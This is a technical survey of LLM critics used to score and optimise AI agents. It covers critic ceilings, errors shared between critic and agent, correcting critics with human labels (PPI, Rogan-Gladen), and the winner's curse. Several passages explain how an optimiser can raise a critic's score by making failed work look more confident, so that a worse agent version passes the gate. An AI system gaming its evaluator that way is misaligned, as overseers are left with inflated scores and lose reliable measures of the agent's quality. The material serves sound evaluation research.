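# LLM critics in agent systems: inherited bias, calibration with human labels, and the effect on agent optimisation

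## Theory: what a critic can tell without an answer key

An LLM critic is a large language model (LLM) that scores or comments on the output of an agent, which is a language model that works on a task over several steps, usually with tools. Agent optimisation means changing an agent's prompt, stored instructions or weights to raise a score, and in many systems that score comes from a critic. The critic can make the same mistakes as the agent, so the score can rise while the agent gets worse at the task. A small set of outputs that humans have scored can help to measure and correct the critic's errors.

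A critic without an answer key needs another standard to score against. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from the minimal assumption that the critic can only compare the agent's answer with the answer the critic would have given. They study an agent that improves by rewriting a skill (a written instruction that the agent consults on later tasks), with a gate that keeps each rewrite only if the agent's score goes up. Existing gates of this kind score against an answer key or run a program that checks the output. They ask how much information the score would still carry if it came from a language model without the key.

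### A critic that solves the task again

Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them correct. A four-option multiple-choice question has k = 4, and a free-text question has so many possible answers that k is in effect infinite. The model then makes three assumptions:

- The critic works out its own answer, independently of the agent's, and gets it right with probability c. This c is the critic's competence.
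- When the critic's own answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
- The critic passes the agent's answer if the two answers match and rejects it if they differ.

We measure a critic by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A critic that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

If the agent's answer is correct, the critic passes it exactly when the critic's own answer is correct, so the true-pass rate is c. If the agent's answer is wrong, the critic passes it only when the critic is wrong too (probability 1 − c) and has landed on the same wrong answer (probability 1/(k − 1)). The false-pass rate is therefore (1 − c)/(k − 1). For a pass-or-reject score, adding up the wins and half the ties gives AUC = (1 + true-pass rate − false-pass rate)/2, and substituting the two rates gives

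AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, solved 62.6% of GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. With c = 0.626 and k = 4, the true-pass rate is 0.626, the false-pass rate is 0.374/3 or about 0.12, and the AUC is 0.75. The same accuracy would give an AUC of 0.63 on two-option questions, where two wrong answers always match, and 0.81 on free-text questions, where they almost never do.

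The AUC exceeds 0.5 only if c exceeds 1/k, the accuracy of blind guessing, so a critic that can't beat guessing on a task can't grade it by this method. Random noise in the scores pulls the AUC towards 0.5 but never past it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper limit on a critic's performance, and competence above 1/k as necessary but not sufficient for a critic to be usable.

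### Shared errors

The assumption that wrong answers scatter evenly is hard to defend. People who write multiple-choice questions pick wrong options that look right, and two models that learned from similar text will probably fall for the same ones. Chen and colleagues drop the assumption by introducing ρ, the chance that the critic's own solution matches the agent's answer when the agent's answer is wrong. That is simply the false-pass rate under another name, so

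AUC = (1 + c − ρ)/2.

This is the formal account of inherited bias, which arises when a critic makes the same mistakes as the agent because they run on the same model or similar ones. The critic's competence at the task, c, can stay the same while ρ rises, which makes the critic worse at grading this particular agent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how large ρ can be in practice. It compared the answers of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. For one pair of related Llama models from Meta, the rate was 97%. The table below puts these rates into the formula, with c = 0.626 and k = 4 throughout.

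| Relation between critic and agent | ρ | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers scatter evenly | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Same wrong option 60% of the time (average HELM pair) | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Same wrong option 97% of the time (related Llama pair) | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Errors also fall on the same questions | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Critic matches the agent's errors as often as it solves the task | 0.63 | 0.50 |

A critic that is right 62.6% of the time, whether or not the agent is right, can match at most 37.4% of the agent's wrong answers. That limit allows a ρ of 0.36, but a ρ of 0.50 means that the critic also fails more often on the questions where the agent fails, as one would expect of two models from one family.

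Taking the critic from another company helps only modestly. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on HELM and about 7 on a larger leaderboard of open models, where sharing a base architecture added about 8 more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more critics. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

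Comparing models' writing may help in choosing a less similar critic. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' writing. Across 38 models, the pairs that shared the least structure still agreed on wrong answers well above chance, but their excess agreement was about half that of the pairs that shared the most (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where chance is 0).

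The independence assumption is also doubtful in full self-critique, where the critic and agent are the same model. The formula with ρ keeps the true-pass rate at c, but a model that always gives the same answer to a question will agree with itself. As a critic it therefore passes every answer, right or wrong, and its AUC is 0.5. With c = 0.626 and ρ = 1, the formula would give 0.31, which is incorrect for this case, so one has to measure both pass rates instead.

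A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a critic that is a copy of the model does most of its damage on questions the model consistently gets wrong. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly in 10% of attempts, picks one tempting wrong option in 80%, and picks each of the other two in 5%. A fresh copy that passes only answers matching its own would pass a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong one about 72% of the time. The AUC on that question is 0.19, so the critic would steer selection towards the mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that consistent errors are common enough to matter. When at least 80% of the answers that GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model from 2025) gave to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

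### Why pooled AUC misleads

The derivation so far treats all questions alike, but real questions differ in difficulty. When an AUC pools answers to many questions, it can be high because the critic gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, even if it can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each, in which the pooled AUC is 0.9 but the AUC within each question is 0.5. This happens, for example, if the agent answers the easy question correctly nine times in ten and the hard one once in ten, and the critic gives every response to the easy question the same high score and every response to the hard one the same low score. The scores depend only on the question, but a random correct response still usually outscores a random wrong one, because most correct responses come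 from the easy question and most wrong ones from the hard question.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions),

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. With only one attempt per question λ is zero, and the pooled AUC, however high, can't establish that the scores distinguish good answers from bad ones. Bulut also shows how large the effect can get. The scores there came from a probe that reads a model's internal signals early in an attempt and predicts whether it will succeed, not from a critic, but the statistics are the same. The pooled AUC was 0.849, and within questions it was 0.496.

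The within-question AUC is the relevant figure for agent optimisation, because a gate compares two versions of an agent, normally on the same questions, and a critic that responds only to difficulty will give both versions the same score. Chen and colleagues prove that this AUC does not change when a critic raises or lowers its scores for all answers to a question by the same amount. Their ceiling also applies to the within-question AUC, with c averaged over questions and each question weighted by its number of correct–wrong pairs. Measuring this AUC requires the agent to attempt each question several times, and only questions with both correct and wrong attempts count.

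### The test on stored outputs

To test the ceiling, Chen and colleagues ran an existing skill optimiser, SkillOpt, with Claude Haiku (Anthropic's smallest model line) as the agent. The answer key controlled the gate and they only logged the critic's scores, so the critic graded outputs from a real optimisation run without influencing them. (In a separate small trial, they put a critic in control.) The log covered 210 answers in research mathematics, 360 in free-text factual question answering and 198 on GPQA. To measure each critic's competence, they had it answer the questions without the key, and counted an unfinished answer as a failure.

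| Task | Critic | Competence | Ceiling | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (k = 5) | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489, within questions |
| Factual questions (free text) | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735, within questions |
| Factual questions (free text) | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634, within questions |
| GPQA (k = 4) | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735, pooled |
| GPQA (k = 4) | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794, pooled |

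Sonnet barely beat the guessing rate of 0.2 on research mathematics, and its scores carried no usable signal there, though they did on factual questions. Correcting for difficulty lowers its AUC on factual questions from a pooled 0.855, which is above the ceiling, to a within-question 0.735, which is below it.

Haiku grading Haiku's factual answers falls furthest short of its ceiling, even though Haiku was slightly better than Sonnet at answering these questions. If shared errors account for the whole shortfall, the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.37 for Haiku and 0.10 for Sonnet. Inherited bias should produce this pattern, but this is one comparison on one task, and noise in Haiku's scores would also lower the AUC.

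The single violation also involves self-critique. Haiku on GPQA reached an AUC of 0.794, above its ceiling of 0.694. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the agent attempted each GPQA question only once, so the AUC is pooled across questions, and differences in difficulty may have inflated it. Second, a critic that sees a worked answer may be more competent than the same model answering from scratch. They write that a grading competence of 0.66 would lift the ceiling above the observed AUC, but by their formula a competence of 0.66 gives a ceiling of only 0.77, and reaching 0.794 takes about 0.69.

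Difficulty seems to explain less of the 0.10 excess than they suggest. The term for it in their model depends on how strongly the agent's accuracy and the critic's competence vary together across questions. Haiku answered 141 of the 198 questions correctly, and at that accuracy the term can add at most about 0.02, even if the agent can solve every question the critic can. Most of the excess must therefore come from something else. The critic's grading competence may really be higher, or its scores may track difficulty directly, not just through agreement. Sampling error probably also contributes, since only 57 of the answers were wrong.

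Chen and colleagues then repeated the exercise with four critics from other developers. On mathematics, these critics solved 8% to 21% of the questions and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash shows the contrast most clearly. It solved 73% of GPQA with an AUC of 0.76, but only 8% of the mathematics (it often ran out of budget before answering) with an AUC of 0.31. Chen and colleagues call the mathematics results near-random, which seems generous, because an AUC of 0.31 means that the critic ranks a wrong answer above a right one about 69% of the time.

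All twelve figures are pooled, and four exceed the ceiling that the formula gives for the critic's competence. So there is reasonably broad evidence for the threshold, below which a critic has too little competence to give a usable signal, but the ceiling has been tested cleanly in only three cases.

An early version of the logging tool sent the critic only the letter of the chosen option, without its text. The critic therefore had nothing to compare with its own solution and appeared to have no ability.

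### Benchmark accuracy as a measure of competence

A developer who wants to apply the threshold needs a value for c, and the obvious source is a published benchmark score. For Sonnet on GPQA, that score could be 84%, which covers only the questions it finished answering. Models tend to run out of budget on questions they can't solve, so unfinished answers can reasonably be counted as failures, which lowers the figure to 62.6%. Sonnet scored 54.7% on harder questions from SuperGPQA, a newer and larger collection in the same sciences that models have probably seen less of in training. With k = 4, the formula gives ceilings of 0.89, 0.75 and 0.70 for these three scores.

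The drop from 62.6% to 54.7% may reflect memorised GPQA answers, or SuperGPQA may just be harder. Memorised answers presumably help a critic grade GPQA as much as they help it answer GPQA, so the lower figure is mainly relevant to new tasks. Chen and colleagues also argue that benchmark scores are too optimistic because solving a question differs from grading an answer to it. By their own argument, this difference should make the scores too pessimistic, because a candidate answer gives the critic something to work from. Haiku's competence is very uncertain, with an estimate of 0.35 on the SuperGPQA questions and 0.69 when they work backwards from its grading.

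### Do critics really solve the task again?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade one another's answers and read the critics' reasoning. The critics tended to write their own solution and compare it with the answer they were grading. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the critic's own solution. Faulty re-solving is therefore a major cause of false rejections, though it leaves more than half of them unexplained.

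Some critics fall back on their own answer even when they have a key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in the key with a wrong one and told critics to grade by the key. On science questions with a random replacement, OpenAI's GPT-4o became less accurate at following the key, falling from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop nearly vanished when the replacement was the critic's own wrong answer. GPT-5 lost only about 2 points on the same test, so stronger models seem less prone to this error.

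Checking is often easier than solving, so Chen and colleagues limit their model to tasks with a single correct answer where the critic has no rubric and no outside evidence. The model excludes cases where an easy check exists, such as whether the units of a result are right or whether one step of a proof follows. A critic that can run code and look at the result isn't relying on its own solution either. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that filtering answers through a critic helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less on questions of specialised knowledge, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it. Even on the tasks where filtering helped most, models gained little from checking their own work.

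These exceptions are narrower than they look, because someone has to write the test or the rubric. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once a specification exists, and that writing the specification is itself a generation task. If the agent's own model writes the unit tests, its misunderstandings can end up in them. Critics that use a rubric can still share errors. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written grading criteria, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that where another critic had made an error, three language-model critics repeated it in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent.

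There is evidence against the re-solving model even on factual questions, which should suit it best. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained small open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a correct answer well before they could produce it. After later training on a changed fact, the models gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one, which a critic that checked for agreement with its own answer would have rejected. The gap between recognising and producing closes once a fact has appeared often enough in training, so solving accuracy understates how well a critic can judge mostly on obscure material.

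Weak critics also err in the opposite direction from the one the re-solving model predicts. Under that model, a critic that can't solve a free-text problem should almost never match the agent's answer, so it should reject nearly everything. But in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark in which humans labelled each step of solutions to very hard mathematics problems, weak critics passed nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Stronger critics were better at labelling the steps of their own solutions than at getting those steps right, which is again better than the model allows.

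A critic can also miss more errors as the agent improves. Zhou and colleagues found that one critic, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. They suggest that strong models make mistakes early and then reason consistently from them, so the critic accepts the solution. For a critic acting as a gate, letting in bad changes is more dangerous than rejecting some improvements, and this problem may grow as optimisation succeeds.

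## Theory: correcting a critic's average score with human labels

When a critic errs mostly in one direction, scoring more outputs reduces the random error in its average score but not the bias. A small set of human labels can correct the average, even if the developer doesn't know what causes the errors. The bias is the mean difference between the critic's scores and the human ones, so a random sample of outputs is enough to estimate it. This method treats the human labels as the truth, so if the labellers also err in one direction, their error stays in the result.

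### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose an agent has produced several thousand outputs, a critic has scored all of them, and humans have scored a random sample. Let Y be the human score of an output (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and F the critic's score. Let n be the number of outputs with both scores and N the number with only the critic's. The aim is to estimate the agent's true pass rate θ, the share of its outputs that humans would pass.

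The mean of Y over the labelled outputs is unbiased but noisy, because n is small. The mean of F over the other outputs is precise but biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two in a method known by the initials PPI:

PPI estimate = mean of F over the N unlabelled outputs + mean of (Y − F) over the n labelled outputs.

In expectation the two F terms cancel and leave the mean of Y, so the estimate is unbiased for any critic, however poor. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". Its variance is

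Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

Critic scores are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, which makes the first term almost zero. The second term shrinks with more labels and grows the more the critic's errors vary from output to output. A critic that scored every output exactly 0.2 too high would do no harm here, because Y − F would be constant and one label would be enough to measure it.

Here is an example with 50 labelled outputs.

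| | Critic passes | Critic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 29 | 1 |
| Human fails | 8 | 12 |

The humans pass 30 of the 50 and the critic passes 37, so the mean gap is (30 − 37)/50 = −0.14. The critic passes 72% of 5,000 further outputs, so PPI estimates the pass rate at 0.72 − 0.14 = 0.58.

Y − F is −1 for eight outputs, +1 for one and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.160. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.160/50 + 0.202/5,000) = 0.057. The labels alone give 0.60 with a standard error of √(0.24/50) = 0.069. Adding the critic's 5,000 scores therefore narrows the 95% interval from 0.46–0.74 to 0.47–0.69, a fairly modest gain. The raw critic average of 0.72 has a standard error of only 0.006, but it lies outside the corrected interval.

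*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists two assumptions that agent developers can easily break. The labelled and unlabelled outputs must be comparable, which in practice means they come from the same agent version working on the same mix of tasks. The critic must also be independent of the labels. Because labels are expensive, developers are tempted to also use the 50 labels to write the critic's rubric or choose its prompt. The critic will then agree with those labels more than it would with fresh ones, and the measured gap will be too small.

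### Weighting the critic

PPI can be worse than ignoring the critic. Since Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2Cov(Y, F), the critic reduces the variance only if its covariance with the human scores exceeds half of its own variance. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the critic a weight λ (unrelated to the λ in the formula for pooled AUC):

PPI++ estimate = mean of Y over labelled outputs + λ × (mean of F over unlabelled outputs − mean of F over labelled outputs).

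With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the PPI estimate. The term in brackets compares the critic's average score on the labelled sample with its average on the other outputs, which indicates whether the labelled sample is better or worse than average. In the example, the critic passed 74% of the labelled outputs and 72% of the others, so the labelled sample was probably a little better than average and the estimate should come down slightly from 0.60.

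Both means in the bracket have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Its variance is

Var(Y − λF)/n + λ²Var(F)/N,

which is smallest at

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)).

In the example, the covariance is 29/50 − 0.60 × 0.74 = 0.136 and the critic's variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, so λ* is about 0.7. The estimate becomes 0.60 + 0.7 × (0.72 − 0.74) = 0.586, with a standard error of 0.054. The standard error depends mainly on the 50 human labels, so more critic scores would barely reduce it. It would be 0.055 with 500 unlabelled outputs instead of 5,000, and would still round to 0.054 with infinitely many.

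However, this λ came from the same 50 labels as the estimate. The fitted λ and the bracket both depend on which outputs were labelled, so their product no longer averages exactly zero, and the estimate is only approximately unbiased. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual standard error also tends to be too small, because it treats λ as known. The paper's remedy is cross-fitting, which means fitting λ on half of the labels, computing the estimate on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

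Mani and colleagues also dispute the claim in *PPI++* that the method always improves on labels alone. The claim holds as the number of labels grows, but people want a critic's help mainly when labels are scarce. With n labels, normally distributed scores and unlimited critic scores, PPI++ improves on labels alone only if the correlation between critic and human exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 1/√(n/2 − 2) with cross-fitting. For 50 labels these thresholds are 0.14 and 0.21, and the critic in the example exceeds both with a correlation of 0.63. For 10 labels they are 0.35 and 0.58. The thresholds are only a rough guide for pass/fail scores, which aren't normally distributed. A developer with 10 labels also can't measure the correlation well enough to tell whether it exceeds the threshold.

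### Correcting by error rates

An older correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model critics. Let s be the critic's true-pass rate and f its false-pass rate. The raw pass rate p then mixes the two:

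p = θs + (1 − θ)f, and therefore θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

In the example, s is 29/30 and f is 8/20, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.72 − 0.40)/0.567 = 0.565. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of 0.091, which is larger than the standard error from using the human labels alone.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 0.72 | 0.006, plus an uncorrected bias |
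| Labels alone | 0.60 | 0.069 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 0.58 | 0.057 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.7) | 0.586 | 0.054 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.565 | 0.091 |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives an identity that explains why Rogan–Gladen does poorly here. When the error rates and the human mean come from the same labelled set, Rogan–Gladen is the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J, where J = s − f. In the example, 1/J is 1.76, far above the best weight of 0.7, so the method overcorrects for the two-point difference between the labelled sample and the rest. For a pass/fail critic, J also equals 2 × AUC − 1, so the weight grows without limit as the critic approaches random guessing. PPI++ works better with a weak critic because its λ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++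 more efficient than Rogan–Gladen.

Lee and colleagues accept Rogan–Gladen's higher variance because the method still works when the share of good outputs in the labelled set differs from the agent's true pass rate. Developers often fill a labelled set with failures, because failures show how the critic goes wrong. If only 20% of the labelled outputs were good, the agent's true pass rate was 0.565, and the critic had the error rates above, the critic would pass 51% of the labelled outputs. The gap would be −0.31, and PPI would give 0.41. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.565, because it uses only the critic's error rates on good outputs and on bad ones, which don't depend on the share of good outputs in the set. Those error rates must be the same on the labelled outputs as elsewhere, which they would not be if the labelled failures were unusually blatant.

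The results of Lee and colleagues imply that, if a critic is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, Rogan–Gladen can beat human labels alone only when that accuracy exceeds about 85%, even with unlimited critic scores. At 90% accuracy, it beats labels alone when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven critics they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

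They also recommend dividing labels unevenly between good and bad outputs, after a pilot with about ten of each to see which error rate is less certain. In the example, about 86% of the variance comes from the false-pass rate, which is estimated from only 20 bad outputs. Labelling more bad outputs would therefore reduce the variance most, although a human has to check an output before anyone knows for certain that it is bad.

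### How many labels a critic can save

One measure of a critic's value is the factor by which it multiplies the effective number of labels, which is the variance of the estimate from labels alone divided by its variance after correction. For PPI++ with the best λ and unlimited critic scores, this factor is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the critic's and the human's scores. In the example, r² is 0.40 and the factor is about 1.66 with the 5,000 scores available, so 50 labels combined with the critic's scores give about the same variance as 83 labels alone.

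Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the critic gives pass/fail scores and the labelled outputs are a random sample, any unbiased estimate based on those labels and scores has at least the variance of PPI++ with the best λ. They also show that r² can't exceed 1/2 if the critic agrees with the humans at least half the time but no more often than the agent passes. Under that condition, the critic can at most halve the number of labels needed for the same precision, so a developer who would need 200 labels without a critic still needs at least 100 with one.

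The condition compares the critic's agreement rate with the agent's pass rate, and is easier to understand in counts. The critic agrees with the humans when it passes a good output or rejects a bad one. The agent's pass rate counts all the good outputs, whether the critic passes or rejects them. Good outputs that the critic passes count towards both rates, so the condition holds exactly when the critic rejects no more bad outputs than good ones. Such a critic agrees with the humans no more often than one that passes everything.

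Self-critique tends to meet the condition on tasks where judging is about as hard as doing. On two-option questions, a critic that grades by solving the question agrees with the human labels exactly as often as it solves correctly. If the critic and agent are the same model, this is also the agent's pass rate. With more options, the critic can also reject a wrong answer by reaching a different wrong one, but this doesn't help when it makes the same error as the agent. If the critic always repeats the agent's answer, its scores can't replace any human labels. Optimisation probably makes the condition easier to meet, since a better agent produces fewer bad outputs to reject, and critics tend to miss more of a strong agent's errors.

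The factor of two is also optimistic for most agents. The proof of the theorem's more general version implies that, under the same condition, the factor is at most twice the agent's pass rate. For an agent that passes 60% of the time, the limit is 1.2, so 50 labels combined with the critic's scores give at most the precision of 60 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor is at most 1.125 on two-option tasks where the critic fails on every question that the agent fails on, plus some others.

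The critic in the worked example does not meet the condition. It agrees with the humans on 82% of outputs, against a pass rate of 60%, and it rejects 12 bad outputs and one good one. For critics like this, Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit of 2/ε, where ε is the critic's error rate divided by the agent's. Here ε is 0.18/0.40 = 0.45 and the limit is 4.4, but the actual factor is 1.66, so not meeting the theorem's condition doesn't guarantee large savings. In their tests on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, pass/fail critics exceeded a factor of two only when strong models graded a much weaker one.

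The limit doesn't apply where checking a task's result is much easier than doing the task, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised critic. Sorting tasks into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, because a critic that is weak overall may be strong on some groups. Asking the critic for a probability instead of a verdict gives more information, but Dorner and colleagues prove that PPI's gain still can't exceed a factor of two under the corresponding condition.

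### Why agent versions cannot share a correction

So far we have assumed a fixed agent, but an optimiser changes it constantly. A developer would like to label one version's outputs and reuse the correction for all later versions. Rogan–Gladen needs only the critic's error rates, so this would work if those rates were the same for every version. Fiedler shows that reusing the correction can fail badly.

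Suppose version A truly passes 60% of tasks and version B passes 55%. The critic passes 95% of good outputs from either version, but it passes 20% of A's bad outputs and 40% of B's. This could happen if B's prompt makes the agent write more confident summaries of failed work.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Raw critic score | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Shared correction, false-pass rate 30% | 0.54 | 0.62 |
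| Correction from A's labels only | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Separate correction for each version | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The raw scores put the versions in the wrong order, and so does a shared correction with the average false-pass rate. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction divides the difference between two versions' raw scores by J. Because J is positive, this can't change the order, and because J is below 1, it widens the gap, so B's false lead grows from 0.05 to 0.08. A shared PPI correction can't change the order either, because it adds the same constant to both scores.

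The table's fourth row is the more realistic case for agent optimisation, in which the developer has labels for the current version and applies them to a proposed one. Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias in B's score is

(θ_B(s_B − s_A) + (1 − θ_B)(f_B − f_A)) / J_A.

With the numbers above, this is 0.45 × 0.20/0.75 = 0.12. A change that lowers the pass rate from 0.60 to 0.55 appears to raise it to 0.67, so a gate would keep the change.

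Fiedler found a real case of this kind by comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but raw scores from the critic, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction based on Qwen's outputs put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero. The critic's J was 0.38 for Qwen's outputs but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14 to 15 points. Part of that error may be chance, since the comparison used a single random split of the questions into labelled and test sets.

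Fiedler recommends estimating J for every version and checking whether it differs between them. A difference is a useful warning sign, but the check requires labels on every version, which sharing the correction was supposed to avoid. The check can also give false reassurance. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the estimated difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

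Two versions of one agent are presumably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the critic's error rates on them may usually be closer. But an optimiser keeps changes that raise the critic's score, and a change can do that by raising the false-pass rate. Dorner and colleagues prove that even real improvement can look like decline. Suppose that, on two-option tasks, several agents each answer correctly everything the critic does, plus some more. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the critic's wrong one and lowers the agent's score, so the raw scores rank the agents in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

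The safe approach is to label outputs from each version and correct each separately, but this takes many labels. With 50 labels per version and the standard error from the worked example, the estimated difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.054 × √2 = 0.076, which is larger than the true difference of 0.05 between A and B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 900 labels per version if the errors in the two estimates were independent. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, because much of the variation in task difficulty then cancels out. PPI also works directly on such pairs if Y and F are each replaced by their difference between the two versions on each task.

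### Picking the best of many candidates

Correcting each version's score separately makes each score unbiased, but an optimiser picks the highest score, which tends to belong to a version whose error happened to raise it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose an optimiser produces 20 equally good candidates, and a developer measures each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.054. The candidate with the largest positive error then scores highest. The expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws is 1.87, so the winner looks about 1.87 × 0.054 = 0.10 better than it is. This overestimate is 0.06 with 5 candidates and 0.14 with 100.

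Real candidates differ in quality, which makes selection less misleading. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) adapts a formula from animal breeding. If the optimiser scores each round on fresh data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²)σκ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, κ is the expected maximum from above (1.87 for 20 candidates), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects true quality. Suppose that true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.054. Then h² is 0.5 and σ is 0.076, and the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is about 0.14, of which half is real. Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible in this case, but its score is about 0.07 too high.

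The problem is worse when most proposals are harmful, as they may well be once an agent is already good. The same paper considers a proposal that lowers the true pass rate by 0.054, which equals the standard deviation of the measurement error. A gate that keeps any measured improvement accepts this proposal 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured improvement over the current version averages about 0.03. If an optimiser makes 20 such proposals and measures each independently, the chance that at least one passes the gate is 97%.

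Many optimisers test all candidates on the same tasks, so the assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic for them. Errors that all candidates share cancel when the candidates are compared, as *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) explains. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement of the winner's score among 20 equally good candidates falls from 0.10 to about 0.07.

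*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated the effect of noise on GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites prompts, using 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark with known answers. If none of the nine candidates had been truly better than the starting prompt, the highest-scoring one would still have beaten it by a median of 2.6 points, and by more than 4.6 points in one run out of twenty. A critic's errors would add to this noise, which is present even when the answers are known.

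The remedy is to measure the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends the same for researchers who choose between prompts, since the bias comes from using the same data for selection and evaluation. For an agent, humans must also score the winner's own outputs on the tasks set aside, because the correction applies to only one version of the agent. The table compares how many human labels several plans need for 20 equal candidates, assuming independent errors and the critic from the worked example.

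| Plan | Human labels | Reported score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Label 50 outputs per candidate and report the winner's score | 1,000 | About 0.10 too high |
| Label 200 outputs per candidate and report the winner's score | 4,000 | About 0.05 too high |
| Label 50 outputs per candidate, then 50 fresh outputs from the winner | 1,050 | Unbiased, standard error 0.054 |
| Pick 3 finalists by raw critic score, label 50 outputs from each, then 50 fresh outputs from the winner | 200 | Unbiased, standard error 0.054 |

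Scoring the winner with fresh labels takes far fewer labels than making every candidate's score precise. The last plan needs even fewer, and it is probably the one that most developers could manage. The final 50 labels are necessary even with only three finalists, because the top scorer among three equally good candidates would otherwise look about 0.05 better than it is. The plan's weakness is the first step, where selecting by raw critic scores may discard the best candidates and favour those with high false-pass rates. The final labels would give an unbiased score for the surviving candidate, but they couldn't recover a better one that had already been discarded. To claim an improvement, the developer also needs labels for the version that the winner would replace.

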